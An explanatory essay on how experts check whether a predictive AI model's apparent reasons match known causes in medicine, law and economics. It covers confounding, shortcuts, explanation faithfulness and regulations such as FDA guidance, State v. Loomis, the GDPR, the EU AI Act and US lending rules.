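# Checking an AI model's reasons against known causes in medicine, law and economics

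## Prediction, causation and explanation: the basic concepts

A predictive model uses recorded information about a case to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a patient will die within a year, a borrower will default or a defendant will miss a court date. Doctors, judges, lenders and economists act on such estimates, usually without having helped build the model. One way to decide how far to trust the model is to examine its reasons. A domain expert (someone trained in the field where the model is used, who need not know any machine learning) looks at which factors the model appears to treat as producing the outcome, called its perceived causes, and compares them with what is already known in the field. For example, a cardiologist would find a heart disease model more reassuring if it relied on smoking and blood pressure than if it relied on the brand of the scanner.

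Agreement with known causes, which some papers call "alignment", is the match between the model's perceived causes and the field's causal knowledge. Researchers disagree about how much it proves. Much of the disagreement depends on a few simple distinctions that are easy to lose track of in practice.

### What a predictive model learns

Prediction, as Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, define it, uses data to map some features of the world (the inputs) to others (the outputs). Their example is a model that predicts infant mortality from health records of the pregnancy. People have to choose the outcome and the candidate inputs, and make sure that the inputs come earlier in time. After that an algorithm can take over. It starts from some rule for turning inputs into a probability, compares the rule's results with what happened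 to the babies in the records, alters the rule slightly to shrink the error, and repeats. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the goal in symbols, as a search for the function f that minimises

E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

where X is the set of inputs, or features, Y is the outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The expression has no term for causes. Any feature that lowers the average penalty can end up in the rule, whatever the reason it does so.

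Medical papers most often report a model's accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. This means it correctly ranked roughly 91% of the about 200,000 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without.

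The AUC depends only on ranking. Dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman's estimate would then reach the 10% at which guidance often recommends the more extensive operation. Calibration is a separate property: how closely the stated risks match the frequencies that doctors observe.

### Seeing and doing

People who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often than people who don't. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) uses this example to distinguish association from causation. Lighters do not cause cancer. Smoking leads people to carry lighters and also gives some of them cancer, so carrying a lighter is a clue that a person smokes.

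Suppose, for example, that 2,000 people in a group of 10,000 smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers will get lung cancer, whether or not they carry a lighter. Suppose also that 1,600 of the smokers and 400 of the non-smokers carry one. Among the 2,000 people with lighters there will be 164 cancers, a rate of 8.2%. Among the 8,000 without, there will be 116, or about 1.5%. A model with no information except who carries a lighter would be right to predict a higher risk for carriers. But confiscating every lighter would not change who smokes, so the same 280 people would get cancer, 2.8% of the whole group. If everyone were given a lighter, the figure would also be 2.8%.

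The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, has a notation for the difference. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he explains that P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that one sees X, which is 8.2% for cancer and lighters. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to set X, which is 2.8% whether the intervention hands lighters out or takes them away.

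Smoking is the confounder in this story: a factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together without either causing the other. If researchers know the confounder and have measured it, they can get from seeing to doing by arithmetic. With Z for the confounder, the formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σz P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The calculation averages the cancer rates of lighter-carriers who smoke (10%) and those who don't (1%), using the share of smokers in the whole population, not their much larger share among people with lighters. That gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, which is 2.8%.

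That smoking is the confounder is an assumption, not something recorded in the data table. Pearl points out that no data set could confirm or refute the assumptions in a diagram like this one, in which Z affects X and Y, and X may affect Y. The assumptions have to come from outside the data, usually from people who know the field.

Treating every correlated factor as a confounder does not work, as Hernán and colleagues show with smoking in pregnancy. Birth weight is correlated with both maternal smoking and infant death, so an automatic procedure would tend to adjust for it. But smoking itself lowers birth weight. Among low-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others, so smoking looks protective. A specialist can leave birth weight out because they know smoking affects it, but the algorithm uses only the correlations.

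Could a machine learn to do this part too? Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, trained a neural network to estimate, directly from a table of observations, how much the outcome would change if someone altered each feature:

E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]

The network learned from simulated tables, for which the true effects are known. On fresh simulations, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.85 to 0.99 in ten of eleven families of simulated worlds, and at 0.74 in the other, which had hidden confounders. This is far better than treating raw correlations as effects, but it still requires assumptions. Where several causal stories would generate the same data, the network's ideal answer is an average over them, weighted by how often each occurs in the simulator. The design of the simulations therefore supplies the causal knowledge that would otherwise come from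 an expert.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

For pure prediction, knowing whether someone carries a lighter may be good enough. A life insurer could profitably ask applicants whether they carry one, at least until applicants learned to leave it at home. After that the question would be useless, but a blood test for nicotine would still work.

This is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The lighter is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that need not hold elsewhere. Medical images contain many shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers, differences in image resolution and demographic attributes that happen to correlate with the disease. If one hospital treats the sickest patients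 and also stamps its X-rays in a particular way, the stamp predicts illness in the training data, but it no longer helps when the model is used at a hospital with a different stamp.

Large, recent models also use shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a large model that handles both images and text sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. "Wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors, was among the concepts that most influenced its answers. Wires appear on an X-ray because a doctor already suspected that the patient was ill. The model was in effect relying on that doctor's opinion, which makes its answer of little use to the next doctor, who wants an independent one.

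### Two causal questions

Someone who asks why a model called a scan cancerous may want to know what in the image caused the model's output or what caused the cancer itself. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in health care, illustrates the difference with a model that detects brain tumours. The researchers used a tool that finds the parts of an image sufficient to produce the model's answer. On one scan the tool highlighted the tumour, but on another, which the model also classified correctly, it highlighted the patient's eyeball. That part of the image caused the model's output, but nobody thinks the eyeball caused the tumour.

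That example is too odd to mislead anyone, but CHAI also gives one that could. A model flags a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an explanation tool lists low blood pressure as the main factor. A clinician will naturally take this to mean that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the explanation shows only that the blood-pressure entry changed the model's output.

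Researchers make the same mistake in published papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects statements from applied papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". It notes that no standard explanation method supports these statements without strong extra assumptions about how the data were generated. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) state as a general rule that these methods by default explain the model and not the world.

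The two questions also require different methods. To answer the question about the model, anyone with access to it can change an input, run it again and see whether the output changes, as often as they like. Answering the question about the world requires trials, such as a clinical trial that changes patients' blood pressure to see what happens, or causal knowledge that a field has built up over decades. The expert's check compares the two answers.

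Even a good model's reasons need not match the known causes. A model that diagnoses infections should use fever, which is an effect of infection rather than a cause. Flaxman and colleagues show that a predictive model can also give almost no weight to a real cause if that cause's whole effect passes through another feature the model already has. Salt, for example, raises blood pressure, which raises the risk of stroke, so a model with an accurate blood-pressure reading may predict little better with a record of the patient's salt intake. An expert should therefore check whether the field can explain why a feature would go with the outcome, and whether that explanation would still hold in another hospital, rather than only whether the feature is a cause.

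### How a model's reasons become visible

To make the comparison, the expert needs some view of what the model relies on. Readable models, such as a short list of rules or a sum of one-variable curves, are simple enough for a person to inspect the whole calculation. For other models, people use post hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after training to account for an output. An attribution is a post hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output or, for images, colours the regions that contributed to it. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can also write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which a doctor or lawyer can read without technical help.

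An explanation that is easy to read can be convincing and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They give the example of a system in which a second component, trained on human-written explanations, writes the explanations. This component will produce good, human-sounding reasons, but nothing ties those reasons to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

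A cardiologist who finds an explanation medically sound has judged its plausibility. She learns something about the model only if the explanation is also faithful, and she cannot determine that from her knowledge of cardiology. Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

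### Three senses of validity

The check is meant to show whether a model is valid, that is, fit for the decision it supports, including in places and periods that its test data did not cover. People who call a model valid may mean any of three things.

The least demanding test measures accuracy on held-out data, which developers set aside before training the model on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on shortcuts, because the held-out X-rays come from the same hospitals and carry the same stamps as the training X-rays.

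A model that is accurate in one setting may not be accurate in another. ADNEX, for instance, learned from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and was later tested on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Such tests, which Van Calster and colleagues call external validation, expose many shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. They also warn that a test on outside data can miss the problem, since the new hospital's images may contain the same shortcut.

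A model can also be an unsafe guide to action, even if its predictions are accurate everywhere. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a certain woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it gives a five-year risk of 11%. If the medication entry is changed to "no", the risk falls to 8%. These figures may accurately predict which patients fall ill, but it would be dangerous to treat them as advice to stop the medication. The likely explanation is confounding by a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. That history leads doctors to prescribe the medication and also raises the risk. A well-known pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk had a related fault. The woman's doctor needs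 an estimate of P(Y | do(X)), which van Geloven and colleagues call a prediction under intervention.

A model can stay accurate after it comes into use and still harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre decides to keep the treatment for those who will live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so patients whom it would have helped now die even sooner, and the model's AUC stays the same or rises.

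The example is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that it belongs to a class of cases that high accuracy on past data, even in external validation, does not rule out. They also prove that if a model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the observed frequencies, both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then introducing it changed nobody's outcome and it was useless for that decision.

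## What doctors, courts, lenders and economists need a model's reasons for

People want to know a model's reasons partly because accurate predictions can still lead to bad decisions. Doctors, judges and economists use those reasons differently, so an explanation that serves one of them well can be useless to another. A doctor wants to know what to treat and whether a particular patient is an exception. A judge needs reasons that the law allows and that the defendant can dispute. An economist advising a government needs relationships that will still hold after the government has acted on them.

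### Doctors: what to treat, and when to ignore the model

Suppose two patients each have a 20% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. One is 52, smokes and has high cholesterol. The other is 76, has never smoked and has normal cholesterol. The first patient can stop smoking and take a statin, but nobody can change the second patient's age. From the 20% alone, the doctor can't tell how much each patient could gain from treatment, or where to start.

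A list of the factors behind the score would help only if the factors are causes that treatment can change. The PREDICT model gives a woman a lower risk if her doctor deletes her blood-pressure medication from the form, so a list of its factors can wrongly suggest that stopping the medication would lower her risk.

Doctors also use reasons to spot exceptions. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so no sensible person would stick with its prediction. Meehl thought such cases were rare, and his book is best known for arguing that formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians, but doctors still have to deal with the rare cases.

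Suppose a model warns of sepsis and gives a fast heart rate and high blood lactate as its main factors. The doctor knows that the patient had a seizure half an hour ago, which could account for both, so she can look for other signs of infection before she acts. If she had only a score of 0.8, she wouldn't know whether the model had already allowed for the seizure. For this purpose, the factors must be the ones that actually produced the score, but they don't have to be causes of sepsis, and here they aren't.

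For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments. The clinicians wanted to see which features led to a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to other people. Apart from the model's reasons, they wanted to know when it was likely to fail, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs.

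Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists for *Hello AI*, a study of how doctors get to know a new diagnostic assistant. The pathologists needed more than explanations of individual cases. Before using the assistant, they wanted to know its strengths and weaknesses and what its designers had built it to do.

Some clinicians manage without much explanation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), by Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, reports interviews with 20 clinicians whose hospitals already used a machine-learning system to detect sepsis. It found that clinicians could come to trust the system through experience, validation and the endorsement of experts, without a deep understanding of machine learning. These studies are small, and people are not always right about what would help them. But the difference between the findings makes sense, because someone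 who has watched a system work for a year has evidence that a newcomer lacks.

The people who build and approve a model also explain it to one another. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including some who worked on credit risk and a medical doctor who worked on models of mortality. To make a model interpretable, colleagues in different roles often compared their ideas of how it behaves. One aim was to build trust between data scientists and the rest of the organisation. Domain experts may therefore begin comparing a model with what they know long before it reaches a hospital or a bank branch.

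### Courts: reasons that are lawful and open to challenge

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee from a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to questions to estimate the risk of reoffending. The scores put Loomis at high risk. The judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

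Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the tool weighed its inputs. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and it required every report with COMPAS scores to carry a written warning. The warning has to mention that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies had raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

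This gave Loomis only part of what he needed for a challenge. If COMPAS had counted a conviction he didn't have, he could have pointed out the mistake. But he couldn't find out how much the conviction had mattered, or argue that the formula gave too much weight to accurate information.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignores sex will tend to overstate the risk for women. The court accepted that including sex made the scores more accurate, and found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. A judge may therefore read a score that depends partly on the defendant's sex, even though it would be unlawful to give a man a longer sentence for being a man.

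The US Supreme Court considered a starker case in *Buck v. Davis* (2017). A Texas jury had to decide whether to sentence Duane Buck to death. A psychologist called by Buck's own lawyer told the jury that black people were statistically more likely to be violent in future. The Court found that no competent defence lawyer would have introduced this evidence. It didn't need to examine the psychologist's statistics, because the law does not allow a jury to punish someone for his race, even if race predicted violence.

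Young people reoffend at higher rates, so a risk model will normally give a young defendant a higher score, but judges often count youth in a defendant's favour because they consider the young less responsible. A serious crime can also justify a long sentence whether or not it predicts another crime. A judge could therefore be right to refuse to use a model even if a criminologist accepted every factor in it as a real cause of reoffending.

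### Economists: relations that survive a change of policy

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations in past data tend to break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. The standard example of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In many countries, unemployment had tended to be low in years of high inflation, and some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

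Suppose that unemployment in some country really follows the rule

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate in percent, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than people expected, wages lag behind prices, labour becomes cheaper and employers hire more.

For decades inflation has varied around 2%, and everyone has expected 2%. An economist who has data only on inflation and unemployment sees 6% unemployment in years with no inflation, 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. The equation u = 6 − 0.5π fits these data perfectly. The government therefore aims for 4% inflation every year. At first this works, and unemployment falls to 4%. Then workers and employers start to expect 4% inflation and write it into their wage agreements, and unemployment goes back to 5% while inflation stays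 at 4%.

Unexpected inflation really did reduce unemployment. The relationship had no confounder like smoking in the cigarette lighter example. Many economists of the early 1960s would have approved the fitted equation because it agreed with what they knew. But the equation did not account for how people would respond once the government started to use it.

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy is less likely to change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to use these to work out how people would behave under a new policy. This requires a lot of theory, and economists disagree about which theory to trust. Christopher Sims complained in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) that many assumptions in the large economic models of the time were "incredible", meaning that nobody had good grounds to believe them. Experts can check an AI model's reasons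 against known causes only where their field has established some.

Some economic decisions can be made without knowing causes. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. A forecast of rain is enough to decide about the umbrella, but deciding about the rain dance requires knowing whether dancing causes rain.

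A lender mostly needs to predict who will repay. But applicants also respond to the lender's scoring rule. If a model gives higher scores to people with several credit cards, some will open extra accounts, which won't make them any better at repaying. The lender therefore has some use for the reasons an economist wants, which concern what causes people to repay. An applicant who is refused, much like a defendant, needs reasons to find out whether the lender made a mistake and what to dispute.

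### Medical software and the FDA

The main American and European rules on these models mostly cover who gets to see what information. None of them requires a model's reasons to match the known causes of the outcome, and several allow a description of the data, the method and the test results in place of the model's logic.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but since 2016 the law has exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires the maker to intend the software to let a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she relies primarily on her own judgement. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January, explains what the agency expects.

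The doctor, or another professional who uses the software, must be able to check it. The FDA recommends that the maker tell her in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, and how the developers built and validated it. She should learn enough about the data to judge whether the patients in it resemble her own, and enough about the clinical studies to see where the software might perform badly. The maker should also summarise the general approach, such as a panel of experts or machine learning. The guidance mentions "the logic or methods relied upon" only as an example of what this summary could include.

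So far, a neural network that nobody can read could pass. But the FDA also expects some information about the individual patient, and one of its examples shows how much it might expect. In that example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly state its purpose and intended users. It still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the developers kept their training and validation data properly separate, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

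An attribution would presumably fill that last gap. The guidance contains no test of whether the attribution is faithful.

The FDA compares software with medical knowledge at one point, when it considers the inputs. It does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test. If the same program also uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established, it remains a regulated device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists this second version as failing the first two criteria, which concern the kinds of data that the software uses. The agency checks the inputs against accepted sources but says much less about how the model combines them, so a model could still use an accepted input such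 as blood pressure in a way that makes no medical sense.

Much medical AI fails an earlier criterion, so the fourth never applies. Software that analyses X-rays or other medical images counts as a device, however well its output is explained. Software that gives urgent advice also fails, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. One of the FDA's examples is a sepsis alarm. The agency cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. The exemption mainly covers less urgent advice based on ordinary medical records, when the doctor has time to review the basis for it.

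### Automated decisions in the European Union

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then would not properly explain the result. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, as case C-203/22. The court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (27 February 2025) summarises the ruling.

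The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the firm to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A suitable explanation might tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the firm thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Loomis had no such procedure, and neither he nor his judge could see the formula.

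This comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A sensible general account of why people fail to pay their phone bills would not meet it, because the customer has a right to know what happened in this assessment. But the ruling doesn't require the reasons to be causes of non-payment. "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years" could be a good answer even if moving house doesn't cause people to miss payments.

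The right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule probably doesn't cover a doctor or judge who actually weighs a model's output against other evidence.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, some uses in courts and many medical devices. Under its provision on human oversight, the staff whom an organisation assigns to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the provision.

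Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account and qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could plausibly comply with good documentation, training and an attribution tool, even if the overseer has no way to follow the model's calculation.

Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The explanation must cover the decision, of which the model may be only one part. A bank might have to explain that a low score was the main reason for a refusal, but the article does not specify how much the bank must say about where the score came from.

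*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for official guidelines that apply the reasoning of C-203/22 to Article 86, so that people learn enough to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. It also notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Article 86 may therefore be most useful for decisions that a person makes with the help of a model, which the GDPR often does not cover.

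The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

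It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, except where a provision has its own date. Article 86 has none, so on paper it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A borrower who wants an explanation today would be wise to rely on the GDPR. Even after December 2027, a patient may have no right under Article 86, because it doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device.

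### Expert evidence in American courts

Before an expert can testify about a model's output in an American federal court, the party calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the conditions of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must have enough facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether experts in the field accept it.

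Test results could satisfy much of what a court requires of a model. If a program that compares fingerprints makes one mistake in 10,000 comparisons under realistic conditions, a judge may find it reliable even though nobody can say how it weighs each ridge. The opposing lawyer can cross-examine the expert, but the expert may not know how the program weighs the ridges either. Secrecy can still count against the evidence, because it is hard to show that someone applied a method reliably if nobody outside the company that developed it can inspect it.

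Rule 702 covers witnesses, which leaves a gap if a party offers a model's output without an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would have applied Rule 702's standards to such machine-generated evidence, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. In a draft note, the committee told judges to consider whether the training data were representative enough for the case and whether anyone had validated the process in similar circumstances. These questions, like most of the FDA's, are about data and testing. The draft has since stalled, so judges still have to use the existing rules.

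Neither rule would have helped Loomis. His case was in a state court, and even in federal courts the rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing. A judge deciding on a prison term can therefore be given a risk score that hasn't passed a test it would face in a contract dispute.

### Refused loans

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or that they can ask for them, usually in an adverse-action notice. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

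The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender discloses must be factors it actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The disclosed reasons must therefore be the model's real reasons, even if they look nothing like causes. A lender that replaced "age of automobile" with a more plausible reason, such as "income", would break the rule.

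Finding the reasons is easy with an old-fashioned scorecard, which adds up points. One method that the commentary accepts compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose those averages are 40 points for payment history, 30 for income and 20 for time in their job. An applicant who gets 38, 15 and 18 falls short by 2, 15 and 2, so income is the principal reason. But in a complex model, the effect of income may depend on a hundred other entries. Income then has no separate points to compare, and the lender needs a post hoc explanation.

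The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, addressed the problem in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), one of the few official documents to deal directly with faithfulness. The CFPB said that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons however complex its algorithm is. It added that post hoc methods only approximate a model, so a lender that uses one must be able to validate the approximation.

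The CFPB withdrew the circular as guidance on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants the actual reasons, but they no longer have an official statement of how that duty applies to machine learning. The National Consumer Law Center explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025).

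### Models inside banks

A refused applicant sees a few lines about one decision, while the bank's specialists are supposed to examine the whole model. From 2011, the main American guidance on doing this was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance, SR 26-2, keeps the test of "conceptual soundness" but loosens it. Under SR 11-7, validators were to make sure that the judgement behind a model's design was consistent with published research and sound industry practice, which is close to checking it against the field's knowledge. The regulators still ask validators to assess the design, the assumptions and the choice of data, but they now add that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important only for some models. For others, they suggest,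 "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

These substitutes can't show on their own whether a model's reasons make sense. An interpretability measure may show that a model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode, but someone still has to judge whether that is reasonable. Benchmarking shows whether two models give similar answers, but they can agree because both have learned the same shortcut. Validators can do better by combining these tools with their own knowledge, for example by checking that more missed payments never improve a score.

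Alongside this test, the Federal Reserve and the other regulators expect banks to compare a model's estimates with actual outcomes and to monitor the model as conditions change. Monitoring might catch a relation that breaks down in the way Lucas described, but only after the bank has started making bad loans. The regulators also ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. A bank that buys a model may not receive the code or the data, but its specialists should still try to understand the design and whether it is sound.

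SR 26-2 is not enforceable, so regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because regulators consider both new and changing quickly. A bank's general risk management is supposed to cover these systems instead. The guidance therefore applies to a conventional statistical model that estimates a borrower's risk of default, but not to a language model that reads the same borrower's file and writes a recommendation.

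The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. It also announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance does not cover.

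## How agreement with known causes is used as evidence

Even where no rule requires it, experts compare a model's reasons with the known causes of the outcome, and they tend to trust the model more when the two match. They seldom spell out why they should, but the argument seems to need five premises:

1. An expert can compare what a model relies on with the causes of the outcome.
2. The explanation she sees reports what the model relies on.
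3. If the model's reasons don't match the causes she knows, she will notice.
4. She is right about the causes.
5. A model whose reasons match the known causes is likelier to perform well in use.

If all five hold, a model that satisfies the expert is likelier to be valid than one she hasn't checked.

Suppose a model that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays has learned to rely on a hospital's stamp in the corner. A radiologist should reject it. For her to do so, the model must rely on something definite that she can compare with what she knows about tuberculosis. The coloured map that explains the model's answer must highlight the stamp and not the lungs. She must notice the highlighted corner and be right that the stamp has no medical meaning. Preferring models that rely on the lungs helps only if they do better at the next hospital.

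A feature can count as a match without being a cause, as fever does in a model that diagnoses infections.

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, doctors and economists were comparing statistical results with what they already knew, and they disagreed about how much such comparisons could show.

### Plausibility and coherence in epidemiology

In January 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, whose work with Richard Doll had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, gave an address on illness at work called *The Environment and Disease*. He listed nine "viewpoints" to consider before deciding that an association is causal, such as how strong it is and whether more exposure goes with more disease. A doctor could use them, for example, before blaming dust when workers in a dusty factory get more lung disease than other people and the difference is too big to be chance.

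Two of the nine compare the association with existing knowledge. Plausibility means that the suspected cause could produce the disease through some biological mechanism. Coherence means that the causal explanation doesn't seriously conflict with the generally known facts about the disease. For example, the link between smoking and lung cancer was coherent with the rise in both over the previous generation.

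*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* distinguishes plausibility from coherence. Results are plausible if you could imagine a mechanism that would have produced them, and coherent if they fit the established theory, assuming that the theory is correct. Plausibility is much easier to satisfy. An inventive cardiologist can imagine how almost anything might affect the heart, so if she approves a model whenever she can think of a reason for what it does, she will approve a lot of bad models.

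Hill gave plausibility little weight. He thought it helpful, but something "we cannot demand", because it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. His example was a nineteenth-century essayist who wanted to show how absurd some statistical associations were. The essayist compared them to the reasoning of a traveller who catches typhus after a night in the cheapest quarters of an emigrant ship and blames the vermin on the bodies of the sick. Body lice do spread typhus, so the essayist had rejected a correct explanation because it didn't fit the medicine of his time.

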